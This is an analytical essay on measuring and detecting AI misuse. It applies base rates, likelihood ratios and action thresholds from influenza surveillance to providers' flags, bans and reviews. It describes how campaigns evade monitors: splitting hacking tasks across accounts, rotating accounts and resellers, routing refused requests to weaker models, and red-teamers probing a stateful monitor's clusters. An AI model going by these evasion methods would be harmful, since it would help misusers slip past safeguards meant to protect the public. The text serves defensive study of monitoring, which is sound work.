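These figures do not give a base rate, because Anthropic does not publish the total number of accounts alongside them. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained users or improved its detection, and a few operators may have opened accounts in bulk. The rules behind the count may have changed too. Anthropic's page for early 2025 mentions only violations of the usage policy, while its page for late 2025 also lists breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported countries. Someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with it.

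In late 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or 0.12% of the total. By its own judgment, that is the minimum number of bans that were mistaken. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 would have been mistaken. Appeals are not a random sample, so to find the true error rate, a provider would need fresh reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans.

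Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how a change in detection methods can affect a count. The company reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when the only method it described was matching against known material. It reported 5,005 in the second half, when it also described classifiers. The classifiers may explain part of the rise but probably not most of it, since they accounted for only about 13% of reports in early 2026.

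A smaller dataset contains much more detail about each account. Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's behavior and matched it to a standard catalog of attack techniques. They found that 574 accounts (69%) had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

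Those percentages describe the selected accounts, not attackers in general. From a larger number of accounts that Anthropic had banned, Guru and colleagues chose those whose activity they could document in enough detail. The dataset therefore leaves out attackers who revealed little or whom the company never noticed. It shows that at least several hundred such accounts existed, but not how many there were in total or what share of users they made up.

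These data are also weak evidence about trends. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also cite an increase in requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could apply its latest detection methods to stored data from both halves.

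### Base rates for groups of users

One base rate for a whole service can hide large differences between groups, just as the overall rate of ILI visits hides differences by age. In the July week, ILI accounted for 3.1% of visits by children under five but 0.4% of visits by people aged 65 or over. An AI provider could estimate separate rates by product, account age or type of use. Pinterest estimates rates for different countries and parts of the site from a single sample by recording how each item's views divide among them.

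Suppose that 80 of the 100 campaign accounts on the hypothetical service are among its 1 million newest accounts, and the other 20 among the 9 million older ones. With the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate in both groups, about 0.7% of flags on new accounts and 0.02% of flags on older ones would be correct. Reviewers would find far more campaign accounts by starting with the flagged new accounts, even though 99.99% of all new accounts are innocent.

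The rates of rare campaigns are hard to measure separately for each group, because each group needs its own sample. If misuse occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations in each of ten products, reviewers need 300,000 random conversations from a given product to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case there, or 3 million across all ten. Much smaller samples are enough for common abuses such as spam.

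Enforcement data alone can't show whether a product's users are more likely than others to misuse AI. About 80% of the 832 accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the comparison also depends on the share of all accounts that used it. If 20% of all accounts used Claude Code, the rate of such misuse would be 16 times as high among its users as among everyone else. If 80% did, the rates would be equal. Both calculations assume that Anthropic detects misuse equally well in all its products and that the 832 accounts are representative.

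If a provider uses past cases to decide which flags to check, later checks can also seem to confirm a wrong first guess. Suppose two groups of users have the same rate of misuse, and 2% of the flags in each are correct. Staff check 500 flags from each group and, by chance, find 12 cases in the first and 8 in the second. If they divide the next 1,000 checks in the same proportion, 600 to 400, they should again expect 12 cases and 8, and the gap will continue only because they check more of the first group's flags.

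Because of the mistake, innocent people in that group would face more reviews of their private conversations and more wrongful bans. If the group were defined by language or country, most of them could do little to leave it. Reviewers who expect to find misuse in the group may also interpret ambiguous conversations less generously, which would raise even the share of checked flags they confirm.

Eales and colleagues describe a similar bias in influenza testing. Doctors may be more likely to test young children and elderly people, who face the greatest risk, so confirmed cases partly reflect whom doctors chose to test. They suggest testing some patients at random, which would also work for AI flags. A provider could reserve some of its reviews for accounts drawn at random from every group, hide the group from the reviewer where possible, and estimate each group's base rate from those reviews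 alone.

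## How weak flags from many accounts are joined into a campaign

Only 0.09% of flags on the hypothetical service are right, so a reviewer who opens one flagged account will almost always find an innocent user. But campaigns often use several accounts, and weak flags on those accounts can add up to strong evidence unless they all have the same innocent cause.

### Three flags instead of one

Each additional flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio again, provided the flags are independent. This means that among innocent accounts, a flag on one makes a flag on another no more likely, and that the same holds among campaign accounts. Suppose a provider knows that three accounts have the same owner, so that either all three belong to a campaign or none does. The odds of a campaign start at 1 to 100,000, and the rule has a likelihood ratio of 90, as before:

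odds after three flags = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 90 × 90 × 90 = 7.3

The probability that a trio is a campaign is 0.09% after one flag, 7.5% after two, and 88% (odds of 7.3 to 1) after three. If 100 out of 10 million such trios are campaigns, the rule would flag all three accounts in about 73 of the campaign trios and 10 of the innocent ones. Requiring three flags makes each alarm far more reliable, but it misses the roughly 27 campaigns in which the rule fails to flag at least one account.

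Accounts without flags are evidence too. The rule will flag about three of 300 innocent accounts by mistake, but about 270 of 300 accounts that belong to a campaign. If one company owns 300 accounts and only three are flagged, those flags are no reason for suspicion.

### Flags with a common cause

The 88% figure assumes that flags on different accounts are independent, which is often false. Suppose a popular online course asks students to write a program that checks a website for security flaws, and the exercise often triggers the rule. Once the rule has flagged one student, it is much more likely than usual to flag the next. The table shows the probability of a campaign for different strengths of this effect, assuming the rule still flags 90% of campaign accounts.

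| Flags in the group | Next innocent account has a 1% chance of a flag (independent) | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 88% | 6.8% | 0.29% |

If the chance is 50%, each further flag multiplies the odds of a campaign by only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), so three flags leave the probability below 1%. If the rule flagged every student who did the exercise, a thousand flagged students would be no better evidence of a campaign than one.

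Grouping accounts by similar text makes this problem worse. It brings together people doing the same thing, and a rule that flags one of them by mistake tends to flag the others for the same reason. For example, Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, and a system that grouped similar conversations would have found a large cluster of flagged job seekers.

Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share an innocent explanation than evidence of the same kind. A course can explain why many accounts send similar requests, and a shared employer can explain why they use the same payment card, but fewer innocent explanations cover both. Some innocent explanations still cover several kinds of evidence. For example, a university class might send similar requests at the same hour from the same network.

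Flags on a campaign's accounts are not independent, because a rule that detects the campaign's method will probably flag most of them. A rule that doesn't detect the method will miss most of the accounts, however many there are.

### Searching for groups without a definition

All of these calculations start from a rule written in advance. Health agencies have the same limitation when a new disease appears, because ordinary syndromic surveillance sorts patients into existing categories. *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance*, a page from the Machine Learning for Good Laboratory at New York University, explains that such a system can put patients with unfamiliar symptoms into a familiar category and miss the outbreak.

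The laboratory's alternative, MUSES, starts from the free-text complaints that emergency departments record. It learns new groupings from the words in them and looks for clusters within particular places or parts of the population. Health staff then examine each new cluster and can mark it "to monitor" or "to ignore" in future runs. The method is "pre-syndromic" because a cluster that staff choose to monitor becomes a new syndrome. The laboratory reports that in blinded evaluations involving New York City's health department, MUSES found more events of public health interest and produced fewer false positives than a leading alternative.

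This is the closest health method to searching AI logs for campaigns nobody has described yet. Clio works in a similar way, and a search of this kind led Anthropic to the coordinated spam accounts. The feedback step would also help with common causes, since staff who had looked into the résumé cluster once could tell the system to ignore it. But a fraudster, unlike a patient, could deliberately blend into an ignored cluster by imitating a job seeker, so staff would have to recheck ignored clusters from time to time.

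### A monitor with a memory of other accounts

MUSES and Clio search for patterns in records that already exist. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from other accounts before the user gets an answer. "Stateful" means the monitor keeps a memory of past requests. It works in five steps.

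1. Score. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. Embed. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, the numerical representation of meaning that Clio also uses.
3. Cluster. The monitor compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest one, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
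4. Accumulate. Each cluster stores its suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. Escalate. If the sum passes a threshold and enough of the requests are individually suspicious, a language model reads the new request together with the stored ones and decides whether to allow it. A request with a high score of its own also goes to this model.

Suppose the monitor adds up the top five scores in a cluster and the threshold for review is 2.5. Five requests that score 0.6 each total 3.0, so the cluster gets a review. A monitor that compared each request alone to a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged none of them.

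Adding scores works like multiplying odds, and it has the same weakness when flags have a common cause. Removing duplicates stops a copied request from counting twice, but a class of students who each phrase the exercise differently could still push a cluster over the threshold. The last step may correct this, because a model compares the requests and could classify them as coursework.

The design is also fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centers rather than with every past conversation, and only a few requests need the final review. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

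### What the tests showed

The test campaigns split hacking exercises among several accounts, so that each conversation looked like ordinary engineering work. Brown and colleagues hid them among recorded coding and web conversations, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, used the same small OpenAI model from 2025.

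| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show the clearest benefit. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, both monitors could catch 85% of campaigns, but the standard monitor interrupted twice as many harmless conversations to do so.

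The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. In the harder test, it allowed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This count includes the full length of each missed campaign, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The recall figures in the table come from different false-positive rates, so they don't show this directly, but they do show that the task gets harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor needed a false-positive rate of roughly 3% in the easier test and 4.3% in the harder one.

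Harmful conversations could be far rarer in real traffic than in either test. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations is about 1,000 times that of the harder test. For example, that test had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor interrupted about 400 of the harmless ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) would have been about 40% even if it had flagged all 272 harmful ones. At 1 in 100,000, those 272 would be among 27 million harmless conversations. At the same false-positive rate, the monitor would interrupt about 400,000 harmless conversations, and its PPV could not exceed 0.07%.

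Filtering the traffic first would help, as Brown and colleagues suggest. If a provider applied the rule with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, about 1,100 harmless conversations would remain for each harmful one. This is still 11 times the ratio in the harder test, and the filter would probably catch less than 90% of campaigns whose individual conversations look ordinary.

The monitor also depends on embeddings that put a campaign's requests close together. General-purpose embeddings match texts on similar subjects, but requests from one project can be about very different subjects. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to match requests by shared purpose, and it found related requests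 better than much larger general-purpose models did.

Brown and colleagues had six testers spend two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. The testers found that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives. The final version therefore looks at several related clusters at once and prioritizes the most suspicious requests. An unexpected benefit of the exercise was that the monitor became more likely to flag people as their attempts to get around a model's safeguards accumulated across sessions, even when they switched accounts. This happened because such people often reuse variations of the same approach.

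### Counting what a user has obtained

Suspicion scores depend partly on how users describe their purpose, which they can easily misrepresent. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose tracking what a user has obtained from the AI instead. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and a place to host the page. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's output and marks which components it contains.

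Magnet then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions, counting each component only once no matter how often it appears. The system flags the user once the combined list covers a chosen share of the components for some attack. This partly avoids the problem of common causes, because a user who asks for ten versions of the same email template still has only one component.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session alone and with one that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history. They used 336 scenarios, and the harmless material included real ChatGPT conversations. The published percentages exactly match the counts below if half the scenarios were harmful. The last column applies the error rates from those counts to a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

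| Detector | Harmful scenarios flagged (of 168) | Harmless scenarios flagged (of 168) | PPV in the test | PPV at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 0.025% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 0.017% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 0.021% |

Looking across sessions clearly improved sensitivity, from 45% to more than 70%. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is much less certain, because it caught five more harmful scenarios and raised one fewer false flag. Magnet caught more attacks than the detector that judged each session alone, but it also raised more false flags, so each flag was no stronger as evidence of an attack (its likelihood ratio was about 21, compared with 25).

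Magnet lost less sensitivity than the 20-message detector when the researchers flooded a user's history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's sensitivity fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43%. The figures for smaller numbers of copies moved up and down, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The method can detect only attacks that experts have already broken into components, and the study covered two types of attack. Professionals may collect the same components for legitimate work. For example, a web developer might build a login page, write a password-reset email and set up hosting for a client within one week.

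Magnet also assumes that each user ID belongs to one person. In one case Anthropic investigated, a single account relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Adding up everything that account obtained would have wrongly attributed it all to one person. One person can also spread the work over several accounts, a problem that Isak and Dressman leave to future research. They suggest looking for links that are harder to change than a user ID, such as payment methods or device characteristics.

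### Which links revealed real campaigns

Payment methods were among the links between accounts in a large case from February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic recognized a campaign because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

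Anthropic had evidence beyond similar wording, which could have come from a popular template. Accounts in the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize because it used several types of account, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

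Shared infrastructure can also mislead an investigator. The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, and found that some of the same accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two linked accounts may therefore share a reseller without belonging to the same campaign.

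Distillation is easier to detect because it requires a huge number of exchanges. Two influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report were much smaller and were detected through different links.

One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated political news. All of the accounts served one program, which requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A request for 15 headlines is ordinary, but few innocent users would repeatedly need that exact combination, so the format was a distinctive link between the accounts.

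The other operation, which targeted Iranians, had no shared account infrastructure and no visible coordination between accounts. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The participants used a shared AI agent whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and account-management rules, and investigators found the same playbook in every workspace. Comparing instructions across accounts could have found this operation, which a search for shared payment cards or network addresses would presumably have missed.

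Correctly linking accounts can weaken the apparent evidence of a campaign if an analyst assumes that every account in a campaign behaves suspiciously. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for armed drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Under the simple model with independent flags, one flagged account and eight unflagged ones would reduce the odds of a campaign by a factor of about a million. A provider should treat the lack of a flag as weak evidence of innocence when an account is strongly linked to a suspicious one.

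In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments appeared in the exchanges. The studio also used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single provider's log covered the whole operation.

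Published cases include only campaigns that somebody found, and Anthropic describes its own as notable examples, not typical misuse. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were discovered through outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that investigates Russian influence. The cases show that shared payments, formats and instructions can reveal a campaign, but they don't show what proportion of campaigns leave such links.

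### Why joining requests requires stored data

A monitor can connect two requests only if it still has a record of the first when the second arrives. Many business customers had zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic analyzed their prompts and responses and then discarded them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement aimed at these customers. The requirement didn't affect consumer plans, because the company already kept those conversations. Anthropic justified it by citing "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

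One investigation shows why Anthropic worried about traffic without records. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic followed up that single flag and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests.

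Businesses had their own reasons to object to retention. Most regulated buyers wanted zero retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Businesses' concerns included what automated review could see, when a person would be allowed to look, and who that person would be. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the view that the reviewer of a customer's data "needs to be one of their own".

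Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 to try to meet both needs. It developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care and law. The records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under its encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search them for misuse, but alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic reads them. The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

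The option is for businesses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to other subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models.

This arrangement addresses the objection about outsiders reading confidential material, but it works less well when the customer is the source of the misuse. If the platform for life scientists had received its own alerts, its operators would have learned which requests to disguise. Separate storage could also make it harder to connect the accounts of different customers, unless the automated systems can compare them.

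Thirty days of records cover only part of a campaign that lasts for months. Storing records for longer would reveal more of the campaign, but it would also retain more private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

### How people adapt to detection

People who misuse AI can learn what a provider flags and change their behavior to avoid it, whereas influenza viruses mutate independently of WHO's case definition. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and later changed the software so that requests Claude would probably refuse went to other companies' models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

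Each flag becomes weaker evidence when misusers adapt to the rule. Suppose they learn to avoid some of what it detects, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 30% while it still flags 1% of innocent accounts. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 30, and three independent flags then give a 21% probability of a campaign instead of 88%. The rule would also flag all three accounts in fewer than 3% of campaign trios, down from 73%.

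When misusers adapt, they can distort trends in flag counts. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. An analyst who counted flags on Fable alone would have seen an apparent decline in misuse, although the same people were continuing on other models. A provider that kept its flagging rule fixed to make trends comparable would also give misusers time to learn the rule.

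Some links between accounts are harder to change than the wording of a request. A campaign needs accounts, payments and a purpose, and repeatedly replacing all of them takes time and money. But no method of combining flags can help much if a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that effective defenses then need additional evidence or mechanisms, such as a reliable way to link identities. Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse such as unauthorized resale. This makes it harder for a campaign to get new accounts, but some innocent users also have to prove who they are because of a mistaken flag.

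## What action a flag can justify at a given level of certainty

A low positive predictive value (PPV) limits what a provider can reasonably do about a flag, but the flag can still be useful. Asking a user to verify their identity is a fairly mild response, while banning them or calling the police is much more severe. On the hypothetical service, only 0.09% of single flags belong to a campaign, which is far too little certainty for a ban but may be enough for a response that barely affects an innocent user.

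### The action threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used decision analysis to work out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a flagged user. Let p be the probability that the user is a true case, B the benefit of acting against a true case, and H the harm of acting against an innocent user, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting does more good than harm when:

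p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability above which action is justified as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of a right action and H is the harm of a wrong one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%.

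### Three responses to the same flag

The table applies the rule to three responses. The harms and benefits are invented, in units where 1 is the harm of having a model reread an innocent user's conversations.

| Response | Harm if the user is innocent | Benefit if the user is in a campaign | Act above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closer automated review | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Temporary limit on the account | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
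| Ban | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

A single flag gives a probability of 0.09%, which justifies the automated review but not the temporary limit. Two independent flags on accounts with the same owner raise the probability to 7.5%, enough for a limit, and three raise it to 88%, enough for a ban. The provider can therefore run the review immediately after the first flag and save the harsher measures until it has more evidence.

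A more severe response does not always need more certainty, because its benefit may also be greater. Suppose wrongly sending the police to someone's home does 100,000 units of harm. If a correct referral brings the same benefit as a correct ban, the certainty threshold is 91%. If a correct referral could save lives and is worth 1,000,000 units, the threshold falls to 9%, well below the threshold for banning an ordinary campaign account.

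Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a series of steps for responding to possible misuse. Anthropic lists investigation before bans in its threat intelligence work, and shares findings with governments only "when relevant". In October 2026, OpenAI announced new measures against violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence. More cautious answers do little harm to an innocent user, so they need much less certainty than a referral to law enforcement.

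### When doctors treat influenza without a test

A doctor can also order a test, so Pauker and Kassirer's model has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test before deciding if the probability is between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. Official guidance on antiviral drugs for influenza follows a similar pattern, although it describes the probability in words, not numbers.

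NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, recommends the antivirals oseltamivir and zanamivir for a patient with influenza-like illness (ILI) if three conditions hold. Surveillance must show that influenza is circulating, the patient must be at higher risk (for example, aged 65 or over or with chronic heart disease), and treatment must generally start within 48 hours of the first symptoms. The first condition makes an influenza diagnosis more probable, and the other two make the drug more useful. For previously healthy patients with mild influenza, the UK Health Security Agency's *Guidance on use of antiviral agents* normally advises no antiviral.

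American doctors don't need a test to prescribe antivirals while influenza is circulating, according to CDC's *Guide for considering influenza testing when influenza viruses are circulating*. CDC's *Influenza Antiviral Medications* says they shouldn't wait for a laboratory result before treating high-risk patients.

The same symptoms call for more caution in summer. Outside the influenza season, doctors in England are advised to treat the highest-risk patients after a confirmatory test, according to the UK government's *Government to combat flu outbreaks by removing red tape* (2025). Until that year, each season, family doctors generally could not prescribe antivirals until the Chief Medical Officer had confirmed that influenza was circulating. The letter for the 2024–25 season, the Chief Medical Officer and Chief Pharmaceutical Officer's *Influenza season 2024/25* (2024), went out on December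 3. The health department told doctors to stop when circulation returned to baseline, according to Community Pharmacy England's *End of antiviral medicine prescribing for 2024/25 influenza season*. Doctors could therefore act on symptoms alone only when surveillance showed that influenza was circulating. The government removed the restriction because summer outbreaks, though uncommon, are no less severe.

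The benefit of treating ILI patients depends heavily on the season, as a rough calculation shows. In the Dutch data, 50% of ILI patients had influenza in peak weeks and 5.8% in summer. UKHSA cites an analysis of trials in which oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6% of patients. If the drug has this effect on patients with influenza and none on anyone else, treating 1,000 ILI patients would prevent about 5.5 admissions at the peak but only 0.6 in summer. In either season, all 1,000 would risk side effects such as nausea and vomiting.

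American guidance for summer is less strict than England's. According to CDC's *Interpreting Influenza Testing when Influenza is Not Circulating for Health Care Settings*, a positive influenza test has a low PPV then, and CDC suggests confirming rapid results with a more accurate test. But if a doctor still suspects influenza in a high-risk patient, CDC recommends starting treatment without waiting for further results. The drugs work best when started early, so waiting for a test can make them less effective.

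For severe illness, UKHSA also advises doctors to treat at once, and says they may stop if a test shows that the drug isn't needed. Similarly, when delay would be dangerous, an AI provider could restrict an account immediately, have someone review it within hours, and lift the restriction if the flag was wrong.

### What it costs to review every flag

Human review is the provider's closest equivalent to a test, but it takes a lot of labor. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the hypothetical service's 100,000 weekly flags, the work comes to about 8,300 hours a week, enough to occupy about 208 reviewers working 40 hours each. They would find at most 90 campaign accounts, or about 93 hours of reading for each account found.

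Pauker and Kassirer's approach can show when such a review is worthwhile. Let s be the share of true cases that reviewers recognize, f the share of innocent users they wrongly confirm, and T the cost of one review, including the loss of privacy. Comparing a review with no action, and then with an immediate ban, gives two thresholds:

review above (f × H + T) ÷ (f × H + s × B)

ban without review above [(1 − f) × H − T] ÷ [(1 − f) × H + (1 − s) × B]

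Suppose s is 90%, f is 1%, T is 10 units, and H and B are 10,000 each, as for the ban in the table. The provider should then leave an account alone if the probability of misuse is below 1.2%, ban it immediately if the probability is above 91%, and have a person review it in between. One flag is not enough to justify a review, but two independent flags are. Three flags raise the probability to 88%, which passes the simple 50% threshold for a ban, but the provider should still review the account first.

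The provider therefore needs an inexpensive, more specific automated check between the flag and the reviewer. The table shows how different versions of that check would change the workload.

| Second stage | Flags left for staff | Full-time reviewers | Campaign accounts left | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100,089 | 208 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Keeps 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 5,081 | 11 | 81 | 1.6% |
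| Keeps 80% and 1% | 1,072 | 2 | 72 | 6.7% |
| Keeps 50% and 0.1% | 145 | 0.3 | 45 | 31% |

A stage that keeps 80% of true flags and 1% of false ones reduces the staff needed for review from 208 to about two. It also discards 18 campaign accounts that the original rule caught, so the service misses 28 of the 100 instead of 10. With the strictest version, one person could finish the week's reviews in a day and a half, but the service would miss 55 of the 100 campaign accounts.

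Reviewers who find one account in a campaign may be able to trace the others, so missing some accounts does not necessarily mean missing the campaign. However, a second stage that does not recognize the campaign's method will probably discard all of its accounts.

These workload estimates are also too low if the second stage's error rate was measured on ordinary traffic. Every innocent user who reaches that stage has already triggered one rule, so most of them, such as penetration testers, are hard to tell apart from people misusing the system. If the second stage flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, the company would need 42 reviewers to handle about 20,000 flags a week.

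Anyone choosing a second stage needs to know its error rates. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers to find new child abuse images. It welcomes OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish evaluation details for its own image classifier, and describes such openness as rare in child safety.

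### Wrongful bans at Meta

Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take a larger part in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several users who lost their accounts, based on reporting by the New York Times.

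Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over the accounts. The flag may have correctly detected the activity but attributed it to the wrong person. Temporarily locking the accounts would also have stopped the hackers, while giving Rodney a chance to recover them.

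More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools, not the new ones, banned the five accounts the Times had asked about. Neither Meta's relative figures nor the petition gives the share of bans that are wrong, and total mistakes could still rise if the new tools make many more decisions than the staff did.

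A good appeals process lowers the certainty needed to justify a ban. In the earlier example with invented units, a ban did 10,000 units of harm to an innocent user. If a reviewer reliably restored wrongly banned accounts within a day, the harm might be only 500 units, and the simple threshold would fall from 50% to about 5%. An automated appeal that repeats the original system's mistakes would not lower the threshold, because wrongly banned users would stay banned.

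### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's best-known disputed decision was a failure to act. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning". The Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months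 ago* (2026) confirms that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page critical of OpenAI by the law firm Edelson. British Columbia sued the company in September, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in other lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies their claims.

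In this case the broad flag worked, and so did the escalation from automated detection to human review. The ban did little good because it could only stop the shooter from using ChatGPT, and the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered after police released the shooter's name. A referral was the only action that might have prevented the attack.

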